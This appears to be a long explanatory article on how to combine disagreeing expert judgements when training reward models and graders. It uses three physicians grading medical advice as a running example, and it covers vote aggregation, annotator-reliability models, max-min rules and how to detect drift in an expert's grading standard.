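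Majority votes can also contradict each other. Suppose three physicians are grading an answer that should fail if the symptoms are urgent and the answer doesn't say so. A thinks the symptoms are urgent and the answer says so clearly enough. B thinks the symptoms aren't urgent and the answer doesn't say they are. C thinks the symptoms are urgent and the answer doesn't say so. The answer passes by two votes to one if they vote on the verdict, but it fails if they vote on each question separately, because two think the symptoms are urgent and two think the answer doesn't say so. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A developer who takes a majority on each criterion of a rubric has chosen to count votes on the reasons, perhaps without noticing that a vote on the verdict could come out differently.

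Comparisons have a similar problem. Suppose physician A ranks "call an ambulance" first, "go to a clinic today" second and "wait and see" third. B's order is clinic, wait, ambulance, and C's is wait, ambulance, clinic. Two of the three physicians prefer the ambulance to the clinic, two prefer the clinic to waiting, and two prefer waiting to the ambulance. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, standard reward modelling assumes that preferences arise from a hidden score for each response. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the best fit gives all three options the same score, as if the physicians had no preferences.

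With numerical scores, the developer can take the mean, which uses more information than a majority vote but lets one extreme rater move the result. Averaging can also make labels look more reliable than the individual experts' ratings are. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.40 on one of the three qualities they rated. Across all three, automated graders agreed with the experts' mean score at kappas of 0.63 to 0.72. The researchers warn that this does not mean the graders outperformed the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's variation.

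### How much harm wrong labels do

Replacing C could change up to 22.5% of the labels. Experiments with random errors suggest that a reward model might still perform quite well after such a change. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark on which guessing scores 50%. Accuracy was 84.3% after training on the original labels, 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random and 75.7% when half were. (Some random labels are right by luck, so the true error rates were lower.) In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 simulated comparisons, and the results still followed the same trend as with perfect labels. The researchers suspect that noisy labels simply require more comparisons.

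Other results are less reassuring about noisy labels. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier findings that Bradley-Terry reward models get worse once more than 10% of the labels are wrong, while human labellers typically disagree about 25% of the time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct in one of the datasets behind several earlier studies, which had reported that language models learn mathematics almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones. Once these correct answers were removed, wrong answers reduced accuracy by 1.5% when they made up a tenth of the data and by 9.8% when they made up all of it. Algorithms designed to cope with noise did no better than the basic method when half the answers were wrong.

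Disagreement between experts is also unlikely to be random. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), it is more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, and reinforcement learning then amplifies the reward model's errors. If 20 of the 400 labels are wrong at random, the errors push the reward model in different directions, but if all 20 concern frail patients, it learns a false rule about them, and another 4,000 answers with the same fault would only strengthen that rule. *CleanRM* (2026) proposes using a few clean labels to correct a reward model trained on many noisy ones, but this requires knowing which labels are clean, which is what A and B disagree about.

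### Weighting experts by estimated accuracy

Verdicts from more accurate experts should count for more. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each expert's accuracy without an answer key. Dawid and Skene developed the method for patient records, where the true answer may be unknown.

The method starts with a guess about each answer, usually from the votes. If two of three physicians marked the criterion as met, the answer starts with a 67% chance of truly meeting it. The method then repeats two steps:

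1. Treating these chances as correct, estimate how often each physician says "met" when the criterion is truly met, and how often when it is not. Estimate also what share of all answers truly meet it.
2. Treating those rates as correct, recalculate the chance that each answer meets the criterion.

The procedure stops when the numbers settle. For the second step, the formula is:

P(met | verdicts) = π · M / [π · M + (1 − π) · N]

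Here π is the share of answers that truly meet the criterion. M is the probability of the physicians' verdicts if this answer meets it, and N is their probability if it does not. The method assumes that the physicians make independent errors, so M and N are each the product of the probabilities of the individual verdicts.

Suppose that π is currently 80%. A says "met" for 97% of the answers that truly meet the criterion and 24% of those that don't. The rates are 85% and 37% for B, and 85% and 40% for C. On one answer, A says "not met" while B and C say "met". Then π · M is 0.8 × 0.03 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.0173, and (1 − π) · N is 0.2 × 0.76 × 0.37 × 0.40, or 0.0225. The chance that the answer meets the criterion is therefore 44%, so the result goes against the majority. This happens because A rarely fails a good answer, while B and C often pass bad ones. In the next round, this answer counts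 as 0.44 of a good answer that A wrongly failed and 0.56 of a bad answer that A correctly failed.

The method infers accuracy only from patterns of agreement. If B and C learned the same outdated rule, their shared mistakes will look like accuracy, and A's correct dissent will look like error. Checking how well the method fits the data usually won't reveal this problem. Three physicians giving yes-or-no verdicts can produce eight patterns of votes, which give seven independent proportions. The method estimates seven quantities from them (two rates for each physician, plus π), so it can usually match the data perfectly even if its assumptions are false.

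In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested the method on training data for language models. One of their datasets, MultiPref, had 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, including some domain experts. The researchers inferred the true preference in each pair, dropped probable ties, and trained with direct preference optimization, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, rose from 35.6% to 38.3%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. With a Qwen model, however, the Arena-Hard score fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

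It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from knowing which annotators to trust. The new labels classed 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting, so the method also removed many more contested pairs. When Huang and colleagues used the inferred labels without the extra weighting, the Llama model scored 37.5% and 45.4%. When they used ordinary votes and removed the pairs in which annotators reported the least confidence, it scored 36.1% and 45.2%. On Arena-Hard, filtering by confidence was almost as good as using the inferred labels.

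Their other dataset, HelpSteer2, didn't identify the annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of ratings as if it were a person. Most scores still improved. The researchers found consistent differences between the positions and argue that these are informative, but the improvement also suggests that some of the benefit doesn't depend on judging individual people correctly. On MultiPref, most of the very low reliability scores belonged to annotators who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. A developer who dismissed specialists because of such scores would often lose people who had done too little work to be judged.

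### A reliability number inside the reward model

The Bradley-Terry formula can also include a number for each annotator. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use this version:

P(annotator s prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / [1 + exp(−βₛ · (r₁ − r₂))]

If βₛ is 1, this is the ordinary formula. With the earlier scores of 2.0 for the ambulance answer and 0.5 for the dentist answer, an annotator with a β of 1 prefers the ambulance answer 82% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 does so 68% of the time. A β of 0 means the annotator chooses at random, and a β of −1 means they prefer the worse answer 82% of the time. Training estimates the scores and the β values together, so comparisons by an annotator who seems to choose at random barely affect the scores.

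An older version, Crowd-BT, treats βₛ as the probability that the annotator follows the scores rather than reversing them:

P(annotator s prefers y₁ to y₂) = βₛ · σ(r₁ − r₂) + (1 − βₛ) · σ(r₂ − r₁)

Here σ(z) = 1 / [1 + exp(−z)]. The two versions describe different kinds of mistakes. In Shejole and colleagues' formula, a careless annotator with a positive β still nearly always gets an obvious comparison right. In Crowd-BT, an annotator with a β of 0.9 picks the worse answer about 10% of the time even when the difference is very large, like someone who sometimes clicks the wrong button.

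Shejole and colleagues tested their method on data with known answers. In one dataset, 4,091 people made 250,249 judgements about which of two faces was older. The ordinary formula ordered 79.01% of pairs correctly, and theirs ordered 79.21% correctly. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, the figures were 68.0% and 69.6%, and Crowd-BT scored 70.0%. The differences became large only when the researchers added fake annotators who clicked at random, always chose the same side or deliberately answered wrongly. The people who collected the face data had already removed annotators who failed obvious comparisons, so it resembled the work of a vetted panel. A developer with three conscientious physicians should probably expect a gain closer to 0.2 points than to the gains in the tests with fake annotators.

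Negative values of β are dangerous when experts belong to different schools. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves the predictions unchanged. If half the physicians consistently prefer the ambulance and half consistently prefer the clinic, the model fits the data equally well with either half as the experts and the other half as always wrong. In practice, the developer chooses between them by assuming that most annotators are right or that a particular one is.

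Using a single β also assumes an expert is equally reliable on every subject. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe newer methods that let reliability vary with the type of prompt or the annotator's background. A cardiologist could then count for more on jaw pain than on rashes. These methods need more verdicts from each expert to estimate the extra numbers. *PEBS* (2026) recommends partial pooling, which makes a separate estimate for each rater but pulls it towards the group average, most strongly for raters with few verdicts. The paper's premise is that a pooled reward model fits an average rater who may not match any real one.

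### Discussion and adjudication

The developer can also ask A, B and C to discuss the 90 split answers, or ask a senior physician to rule on them, instead of estimating who is right. Discussion can bring out facts that no formula can find. If B missed that a patient takes blood thinners, C can point it out, and B may change the verdict. At five minutes an answer, the discussion would take seven and a half hours, or 22.5 hours of physicians' time in total.

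The most relevant evidence on training comes from Zhu and Kang's work on database queries. They took 600 examples in which people had translated a question into a query. One researcher proposed corrections, a second checked them and a third joined in when the two disagreed. They found errors in 372 (62%). Models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones, a bigger effect than most of the weighting methods produced. Correcting labels may therefore improve a model more than finding better ways to combine flawed ones.

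But only two of the corrections led to a conflict that needed the third researcher. A query has a stated purpose and the researchers can inspect what it returns, so careful people usually end up agreeing. Physicians can't check whether an ambulance was necessary by observing what would have happened to the same patient without it. In a medical discussion, B might also give way because A is more senior or persistent, and the final label would then look unanimous. A single adjudicator is quicker but replaces three standards with one. The developer can see what the discussion achieved by asking each physician for a private verdict before and after it, along with the reason for any change.

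### Leaving out contested answers

Another option is to train only on answers the experts agree on. For A and B, this leaves 310 answers, of which 270 pass. If the other 90 were confusing or badly written, the model loses little. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests flagging items on which annotators contradict their own earlier verdicts, then reviewing, revising or excluding those items. But if the 90 answers are about borderline symptoms, dropping them removes the cases on which the model most needs guidance. The model will still have to answer people with these symptoms, but without an agreed standard to follow.

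*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with four others. The researchers asked 1,095 members of the public in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender, with about three raters per response. They combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven models on each version with direct preference optimization, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' outputs.

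| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Mean rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, which majority votes and unanimity discard. The amount of data may explain part of the result. Raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, so the unanimous set probably contained about 260 responses, while the full set contained 5,475 ratings. Comparing the mean with the majority vote is fairer, because each produces at most one label per response. The mean did clearly better, perhaps because it still reflects one person's view that a response is very toxic when two others find it harmless.

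The experiment also gives a high score to any rule that makes a model much less toxic, whether or not the raters wanted it to go that far. If A, B and C were the raters, the equivalent test would count how often the model recommends urgent care, and the most alarmist model would score highest.

### Training on the split

Rather than turn a vote of two to one into a plain "met", the developer can train a grader or reward model to predict the split. If s is the share of physicians who said "met" and p is the model's predicted probability, the penalty is:

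−[s · log p + (1 − s) · log(1 − p)]

This is smallest when p equals s, so an answer that two of three physicians passed teaches the model to predict 67%. But three physicians are too few to measure the split reliably. If the profession were evenly divided on an answer, three randomly chosen physicians would still all agree a quarter of the time.

A predicted split lets the developer weigh errors by how much harm they do. Suppose that missing an emergency is k times as bad as sending someone to hospital needlessly, and that the developer treats the predicted share of "not met" verdicts as the chance that an answer is dangerous. Failing the answer then does less expected harm than passing it whenever that chance is above 1 / (1 + k), which is 10% if k is 9. A majority vote uses a threshold of 50%, which is right only if both errors are equally bad. With just A and B, a cautious developer might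 fail any answer that either expert failed. That would fail 130 of the 400 answers, though both experts failed only 40.

Some researchers want the language model's own answers to reproduce the spread of human opinion. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trains on detailed data about how people's values are distributed, and notes that few papers have attempted this kind of training. This approach makes sense for a model that has to predict survey results. But if two thirds of physicians would send the man with the aching jaw to hospital, a model that matched them would tell one in three such men to stay at home. Training the grader on the split avoids this, because the developer can still choose a single rule for turning the grader's prediction into advice.

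### A reward model for each school of thought

Developers can also train a separate model for each group of experts. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), a main language model works with smaller models, each trained on texts from a particular community. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* objects that this approach assumes each small model represents its community well, which is difficult to check.

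The groups may not be very uniform. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on ratings from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black participants. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by only 0.035, about half the difference between using the mean and using the majority vote. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group, so people in the same group disagreed substantially. Medical schools of thought might be more uniform, but a panel of three is too small to test this, since each school has one or two members.

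With several reward models, the developer needs a rule for combining them. One is a max-min objective, which chooses the answer whose lowest score from any group is highest. Suppose that A and C belong to one school and B to another, and that their reward models give these invented scores:

| Advice | Score from A and C's school | Score from B's school | Average per physician | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
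| Call an ambulance | 10 | 2 | 7.3 | 2 |
| See your doctor today | 1 | 9 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Phone an urgent-care line now | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6 |

Averaging selects the ambulance, but the max-min rule selects the urgent-care line, which both schools find acceptable. That looks like a sensible compromise, and it protects B from being outvoted every time.

However, comparisons determine only the gaps between a reward model's scores, so adding 5 to all the scores from B's school would fit B's choices equally well. The lowest scores would then be 7, 1 and 6, and the max-min rule would pick the ambulance even though nobody's preferences had changed. Ranking by average score would still give the same order. A developer who uses max-min must therefore set a common zero first, for example by scoring the model's current answer as zero for both schools, and decide what size of gap in one school's scores equals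 a given gap in the other's. Max-min also gives the worst-served school the same power even if it has few members or its view rests on a factual mistake.

### Professional positions and the need for one answer

Jafari and colleagues have a more basic objection to averaging, arguing that combined labels are "arithmetic compromises" that erase the psychiatrists' clinical philosophies. They recommend methods that preserve disagreement and learn from it. An average can produce advice that no clinician would give, such as a warm, open-ended conversation interrupted every few lines by a disclaimer.

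Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence outside medicine. In *Hidden Consensus*, they asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses each had majority approval. Training on a single winner would treat the other acceptable responses as failures. One type of response won on only 14 prompts but had majority approval on 73. Chua and colleagues trained no model, so their study shows what information single-winner labels lose, but not how a model trained on them would behave. Pass-or-fail verdicts like those of A, B and C avoid this loss because they let several answers to the same question pass.

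But a deployed model still has to tell the man with the aching jaw something. Even "physicians disagree about this" is an answer, and a bad one if he is having a heart attack. If every position stays in the training data, the answer he gets depends on how the training method handles conflicting examples.

The model can sometimes respect both experts' positions by asking a question. Suppose physician A recommends going to the hospital because a missed heart attack can be fatal, while physician B hesitates because needless visits harm frail patients. The model could ask whether the patient is frail. The physicians might then agree about most patients, but they would still disagree about some, and the model would have to act on incomplete information.

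For those cases, a named body could make the decision openly. A panel of clinicians and patients might rule that answers should always tell adults with jaw pain and sweating to call an ambulance, publish its reasons and any dissent, and set a date for review. Physicians would then judge only whether an answer follows the rule. Bentley and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by using a clinical form that specified in advance how serious a missing disclaimer was. Chua and colleagues cite work in social choice that treats combining preferences as a value judgement rather than a neutral technical step. On that view, a developer who takes a majority vote is also making policy, but without giving reasons that anyone could challenge.

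A panel works slowly, cannot foresee every combination of symptoms, and may reflect the interests of whoever appointed it. It also helps only with disagreements about values or acceptable risk. When A and B disagree because one of them misread the message, they need to reread it.

### Which rule gives the better model?

Liu and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is deciding what to estimate: the average view, a group's view, an individual's view or some robust combination. Without data on patient outcomes, tests tend to favour whichever rule for combining judgements shares their assumption. The model trained on majority votes has an advantage if a new panel judges the models by majority vote, and max-min has one if the test measures how satisfied the least satisfied school is. Shejole and colleagues avoided this problem by using known ages, but they ranked photographs and did not train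 a language model. Ali and colleagues trained language models on labels combined in different ways, but had no independent standard for how the models should behave.

A stronger experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers could start with old medical cases in which later records show whether the patient had an emergency. Physicians would judge answers to the patients' first messages without seeing the outcomes. The researchers would then train copies of one model on the same verdicts, using a different method for handling disagreement in each copy. The methods would be majority vote, Dawid-Skene weighting, discussion, removal of contested answers, the full split and max-min. Each copy would need the same number of training examples, or at least a comparison model trained on a random sample of equal size, to separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of data. On new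 cases with known outcomes, the researchers would count how many emergencies each model missed and how many people it told to go to hospital unnecessarily.

The developer should also repeat the whole procedure with a different panel of physicians. If changing the panel affects the model's advice more than changing the rule does, the developer should spend money on more physicians before developing a more sophisticated rule.

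Such a test could settle which rule makes fewer factual mistakes. A model that missed fewer emergencies and sent fewer people to hospital needlessly would be better by anyone's standard. But if one model missed fewer emergencies and caused more needless visits, A and B could look at the same results and still prefer different models. Old records would also have gaps, because patients who stayed at home and recovered often don't appear in them. And for qualities such as empathy, a later diagnosis can't show who was right.

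## Detecting change in an expert's own standard

Votes, weights and panels all depend on each physician's judgments, but a physician may judge the same answer differently at different times. Suppose physician A marked the urgent-care criterion as met for 82.5% of the answers in January. In April she judges new answers from a newer version of the model and marks it as met for only 70%. She may have become stricter, but there are at least four other explanations, and each calls for a different response.

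| Explanation | What the developer would see | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A is inconsistent, and the fall is chance | She contradicts herself about as often within a week, equally in both directions | Repeat some answers after a few days |
| A was tired | Her verdicts shift during long sessions and recover after a break | Shuffle the answers, then compare the start and end of each session |
| A has a new, stricter standard | She fails old answers that she used to pass, and goes on doing so | Repeat old answers after some months |
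| A is following a new guideline | Her changes date from its publication and concern the cases it covers | Ask for her reasons, and see whether B and C changed too |
| The new model's answers are worse | She judges old answers as she did before | Repeat old answers after some months |

Judgement drift is a lasting change in the standard an expert applies, whether or not the change is justified. The most useful check is to mix some of the answers that expert A judged in January into A's April work without telling A. These repeated answers are called anchor items. Because their text hasn't changed, the new model can't be the reason if A's verdicts on them change. But people also contradict themselves when their standards haven't moved, so the developer needs to know how much of this inconsistency to expect.

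### How well experts repeat themselves

HealthBench has no repeat verdicts by the same physician, so the closest evidence comes from scientists. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. A language model had written six, and a person had written the seventh, which appeared both times. The researchers did not know that any idea would return.

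The two ratings of the repeated idea, on a scale from 0 to 10, had an intraclass correlation of 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.76). This is only moderate agreement for the same person rating the same text. One researcher's score would have to move by about 4.4 points, nearly half the scale, to stand out from ordinary inconsistency. Agreement was worst for clarity, at a kappa of 0.28, and best for acceptability, at 0.63.

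The study is better evidence of inconsistency than of drift, despite its title. The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, but the confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general change. Each researcher also saw only one repeated idea, and some may have scored it higher because it was familiar, without becoming more generous towards other ideas.

More repeats per person make it easier to detect a change in their standard. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied how often the phrase "rather than" irritates readers of research papers. Two of the researchers each labelled 1,000 uses as annoying, legitimate or unsure. In each of two batches, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers. One annotator kept 61 of 80 labels and the other 67. Most of the changes were between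 "legitimate" and "unsure". The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it, so the repeats show no sign of a trend.

However, the second annotator found 5.6% of the phrases from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, while the rate within each batch was flat. The batches contained different samples, which could explain the jump. The hidden repeats can't show whether the annotator's standard also changed between batches, because each one appeared twice within the same batch. A developer who repeats January's answers only in January would likewise be unable to detect a change in the expert's standard after January.

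Over longer periods, experts may repeat some parts of a judgement more consistently than others. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes one expert reader who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "negotiation" or "return". The reader did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries were fairly stable, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but the kappas for the labels were only 0.17 to 0.29. Unfamiliarity with the functions can't explain the low agreement on labels, because the reader had invented them.

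These numbers come from one person doing an unusual task, so they won't carry over to medicine, but the same split could easily occur there. A might notice the same sentence about seeing a dentist in both January and April, but call it dangerous the first time and only unhelpful the second. If she marks the sentence as well as giving a verdict, the developer can tell whether she missed the problem in April or judged it differently.

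### Verdicts without an opinion behind them

Some people contradict themselves because they never had an opinion. Political scientists noticed this in the 1960s, when people who were asked the same survey questions months apart gave almost random answers on several issues. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same thing happens when people rate language models. They distinguish non-attitudes, where the rater has no view but answers anyway, from constructed preferences, which the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems important.

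They looked for signs of both in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people who were not domain experts scored items on a 100-point scale. When the same person had scored two similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure overstates the inconsistency, because four of its seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that should have affected the score. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29% of the ratings still differed by more than 15 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0.

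Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave conflicting scores to identical answers to the same prompt. The scores were 35 points apart on average. The researchers chose these cases because the scores conflicted, so we can't tell from them how common such conflicts are. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a chatbot's reply to "Hello", and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these 14, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

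Physicians surely have real opinions about whether a possible heart attack is an emergency, but they may have none about whether an answer's empathy deserves a 3 or a 4. If the form requires a number, they will enter one anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers shift dramatically when people can choose "I don't know". A similar option would let A leave such items blank, giving the developer fewer but less noisy scores.

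Another option is to remove inconsistent raters, but this may favor the most severe raters, who are not necessarily right. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the raters had given scores about 13 points higher, so the researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the combined verdicts too permissive. But raters who give nearly everything 100 have little room to contradict themselves, so their consistency doesn't show that their scores are right. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

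Changing the feedback form can also make an expert's standard appear to have changed. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual responses and, separately, choices between pairs of the same responses. The preference implied by the scores differed from the direct choice in 58% of 500 comparisons for human annotators, and in 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. "Equal" counted as a third result, so random answers would have differed about 67% of the time. This does not show that individuals contradicted themselves, because different annotators may have given the scores and the choices. But a developer who switches from scores to comparisons should expect many preferences to change even if every expert's standard stays the same.

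The choice between scores and comparisons also affected test results. Bansal, Dang and Grover used reward models to choose the best of several responses. When people compared the results, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores improved it by 5.3. When people scored the results instead, the improvements were 4 and 5 points. A developer who changes the form of feedback between two tests could therefore mistake the effect of that change for progress or decline.

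### How grading changes the grader

Judging answers can change an expert's standard. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for this after a study of EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. Nine software practitioners used it to check whether a model had correctly picked out the well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. Within the 40 minutes they were allowed, five wanted new criteria because they had noticed kinds of error they hadn't expected.

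The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants at first failed any output whose list included an item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said another participant, who was unsure how to treat hashtags.

People have to grade outputs to discover the criteria they need for grading, so none of this means that the participants were careless. A developer can allow for that discovery by treating the first 20 or 30 answers as practice and letting A, B and C revise the rubric afterwards. The three then judge the practice answers again, so that their earliest verdicts don't follow an outdated rubric.

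One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that did not seem bad, only to match earlier grades. A physician who recognises an anchor item could do the same, and her consistent grades would then hide a real change in her standard. Leaving longer gaps between repeats and mixing the anchor items with many new answers both make this less likely.

Improvements in the model may also change an expert's standard. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite earlier research in which the share of a category in a sample affected how readily people applied it, so they kept some examples from older papers in their second batch. If the model stops giving dangerous advice, A may start to fail answers that she would once have passed. The developer would then see a steady pass rate and conclude that the update had achieved nothing. Keeping a fixed share of clearly bad answers in every batch may reduce this effect,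 and anchor items should reveal it if it still occurs.

Fatigue is harder to separate from these changes. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that people evaluating models' answers over three rounds relied more on surface features, such as fluent wording, as the tasks became denser. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the evaluation forms between rounds, so the evaluators may have been tired or may have struggled with harder questions or unfamiliar forms. In Zhang and colleagues' study, neither the time of day nor an idea's position in the list had a clear effect on its score, but seven ideas are probably too few to cause fatigue.

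To test an expert for fatigue, the developer could put the same anchor items near the start of some sessions and near the end of others. If she passes more of them late in the day and returns to her usual verdicts the next morning, her standard hasn't changed. She needs shorter sessions, and only her late verdicts need to be reviewed.

### Testing A with 100 anchor items

Suppose the developer picks 100 of January's 400 answers at random and mixes them into A's work in April, and she repeats her earlier verdict on 78 of them. As a baseline, suppose she also judged 100 answers twice within one week in January and repeated 80 of her verdicts. A developer who tracked only self-agreement would see it go from 80% to 78% and conclude that nothing had changed.

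The direction of the changes suggests that A has become stricter. Of the 22 verdicts that changed in April, 17 went from "met" to "not met" and 5 went the other way. If A were only inconsistent, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 would be about 0.017 (exact McNemar test). Her pass rate on the same 100 answers fell by 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 21. That drop accounts for most of the fall from 82.5% to 70% on the fresh answers, so the new model may be no worse than the old one.

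The test is valid only if the developer ignores A's first verdicts when choosing the anchor items. Suppose A's standard has not changed, but if she graded all 400 answers again, 33 passes would become fails and 33 fails would become passes by chance. That is 10% of the 330 answers she passed and 47% of the 70 she failed. If the developer used 50 answers from each group as anchor items, about 5 verdicts would change to fail and about 24 to pass, so A would seem to have lowered her standard.

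Examiners who mark essays can also become stricter or more lenient over time, and educational testing has a standard way to measure this, the many-facet Rasch model. For yes-or-no verdicts it is:

log[P(met) / P(not met)] = quality of the answer − severity of the physician − difficulty of the criterion

To study drift, the developer gives each physician a separate severity for each period. On A's anchor items, her severity rose by an estimated 1.22, the natural logarithm of 17/5. A stricter standard matters most for borderline answers. If A had an 80% chance of passing a certain answer in January, she now has a 54% chance of passing it, while a 95% chance has fallen to 85%.

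The model can also use answers that A judged only once, provided that B and C judged some of the same ones. If A fails many more answers than B and C do in April, but did not in January, she has probably become stricter. However, if all three physicians become stricter together, their verdicts look the same as if the answers had got worse, and only anchor items can distinguish the two cases. The basic model assumes that A's severity changes equally for every kind of answer, so it could miss a change that affects only her verdicts on answers about frail patients.

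No statistical test can show whether the change is justified. Suppose a new guideline on chest and jaw pain came out in February, and 13 of the 17 stricter verdicts concern those symptoms. The other changes are almost balanced, with 4 stricter and 5 more lenient. A has probably updated her medical knowledge and kept her general standard. The developer should ask her to explain a sample of her verdicts, including some that did not change, so that the request doesn't reveal which ones changed. If B and C have not changed their verdicts on the same symptoms, they may not have read the guideline yet, and the new standard should apply to them too.

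Detecting a loss of consistency takes many more repeated answers than detecting a shift in strictness. Suppose A's self-agreement fell from 80% to 70%, with changes equally likely in both directions. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the developer would need about 290 repeated answers in each period, each time nearly three quarters of A's original workload. A smaller set might still reveal a shift in strictness, although 100 anchor items would miss one as large as A's about 30% of the time.

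### Watching for drift continuously

Three physicians who each take the test every month produce 36 results a year. With the usual 5% threshold, nearly two of these could be false alarms even if nobody's standard changed. False alarms become much more likely if the developer checks after every verdict and stops at the first worrying result.

Sequential tests let the developer check as often as they like. One such test uses a series of imaginary bets. The developer starts with $1 and, whenever A changes her verdict on an anchor item, bets half the money at even odds that the new verdict is stricter. The fund grows by half if it is and shrinks by half if the verdict is more lenient. If her standard has not moved, the bets are fair and, by Ville's inequality, the chance of the fund ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check the fund after every verdict and raise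 an alarm if it reaches $20.

After 17 stricter changes and 5 more lenient ones, the fund stands at 1.5¹⁷ × 0.5⁵, or about $31. That is enough for an alarm if the developer cares only about strictness. To detect leniency as well, the developer needs a second fund for bets in the other direction, and each fund must reach $40 to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. The same 22 changes that gave a fairly convincing result in the single test might then be too few for an alarm. Checking at any time therefore requires more anchor items.

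*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses bets of this kind to separate a change in a judge from a change in what it judges. The judge is a language model that scores another AI system's output every day. If the scores fall, the system may have got worse, or the company behind the judge may have quietly updated the judge. Li therefore runs two tests side by side. The first tracks the scores of new outputs. For the second, the current judge regularly rescores a fixed set of anchor items, and the test tracks the gap between its scores and those people gave the same items earlier. A change in the system can't affect the second test, because the anchor items and their human scores stay the same.

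The two tests can still mislead if the developer acts too soon. A stricter judge also lowers the scores of new outputs, so the system test may raise an alarm before the anchor test has enough evidence. Li's method therefore waits for a set number of items after an alarm about the system. If the anchor test has raised an alarm by the end of that wait, the method attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise it attributes the change to the system. When both have changed, the method will usually identify only the judge, so the developer has to check the system again with a judge they trust.

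Li tried the method on two real changes. When a newer Gemini model replaced the original judge, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li kept the judge but gave it a stricter prompt, which also lowered the scores of new outputs, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs with a waiting period of 300 items. In a second set of experiments, on summaries, its attribution was correct in all 240 runs. The common practice of repeating an ordinary test after every item raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

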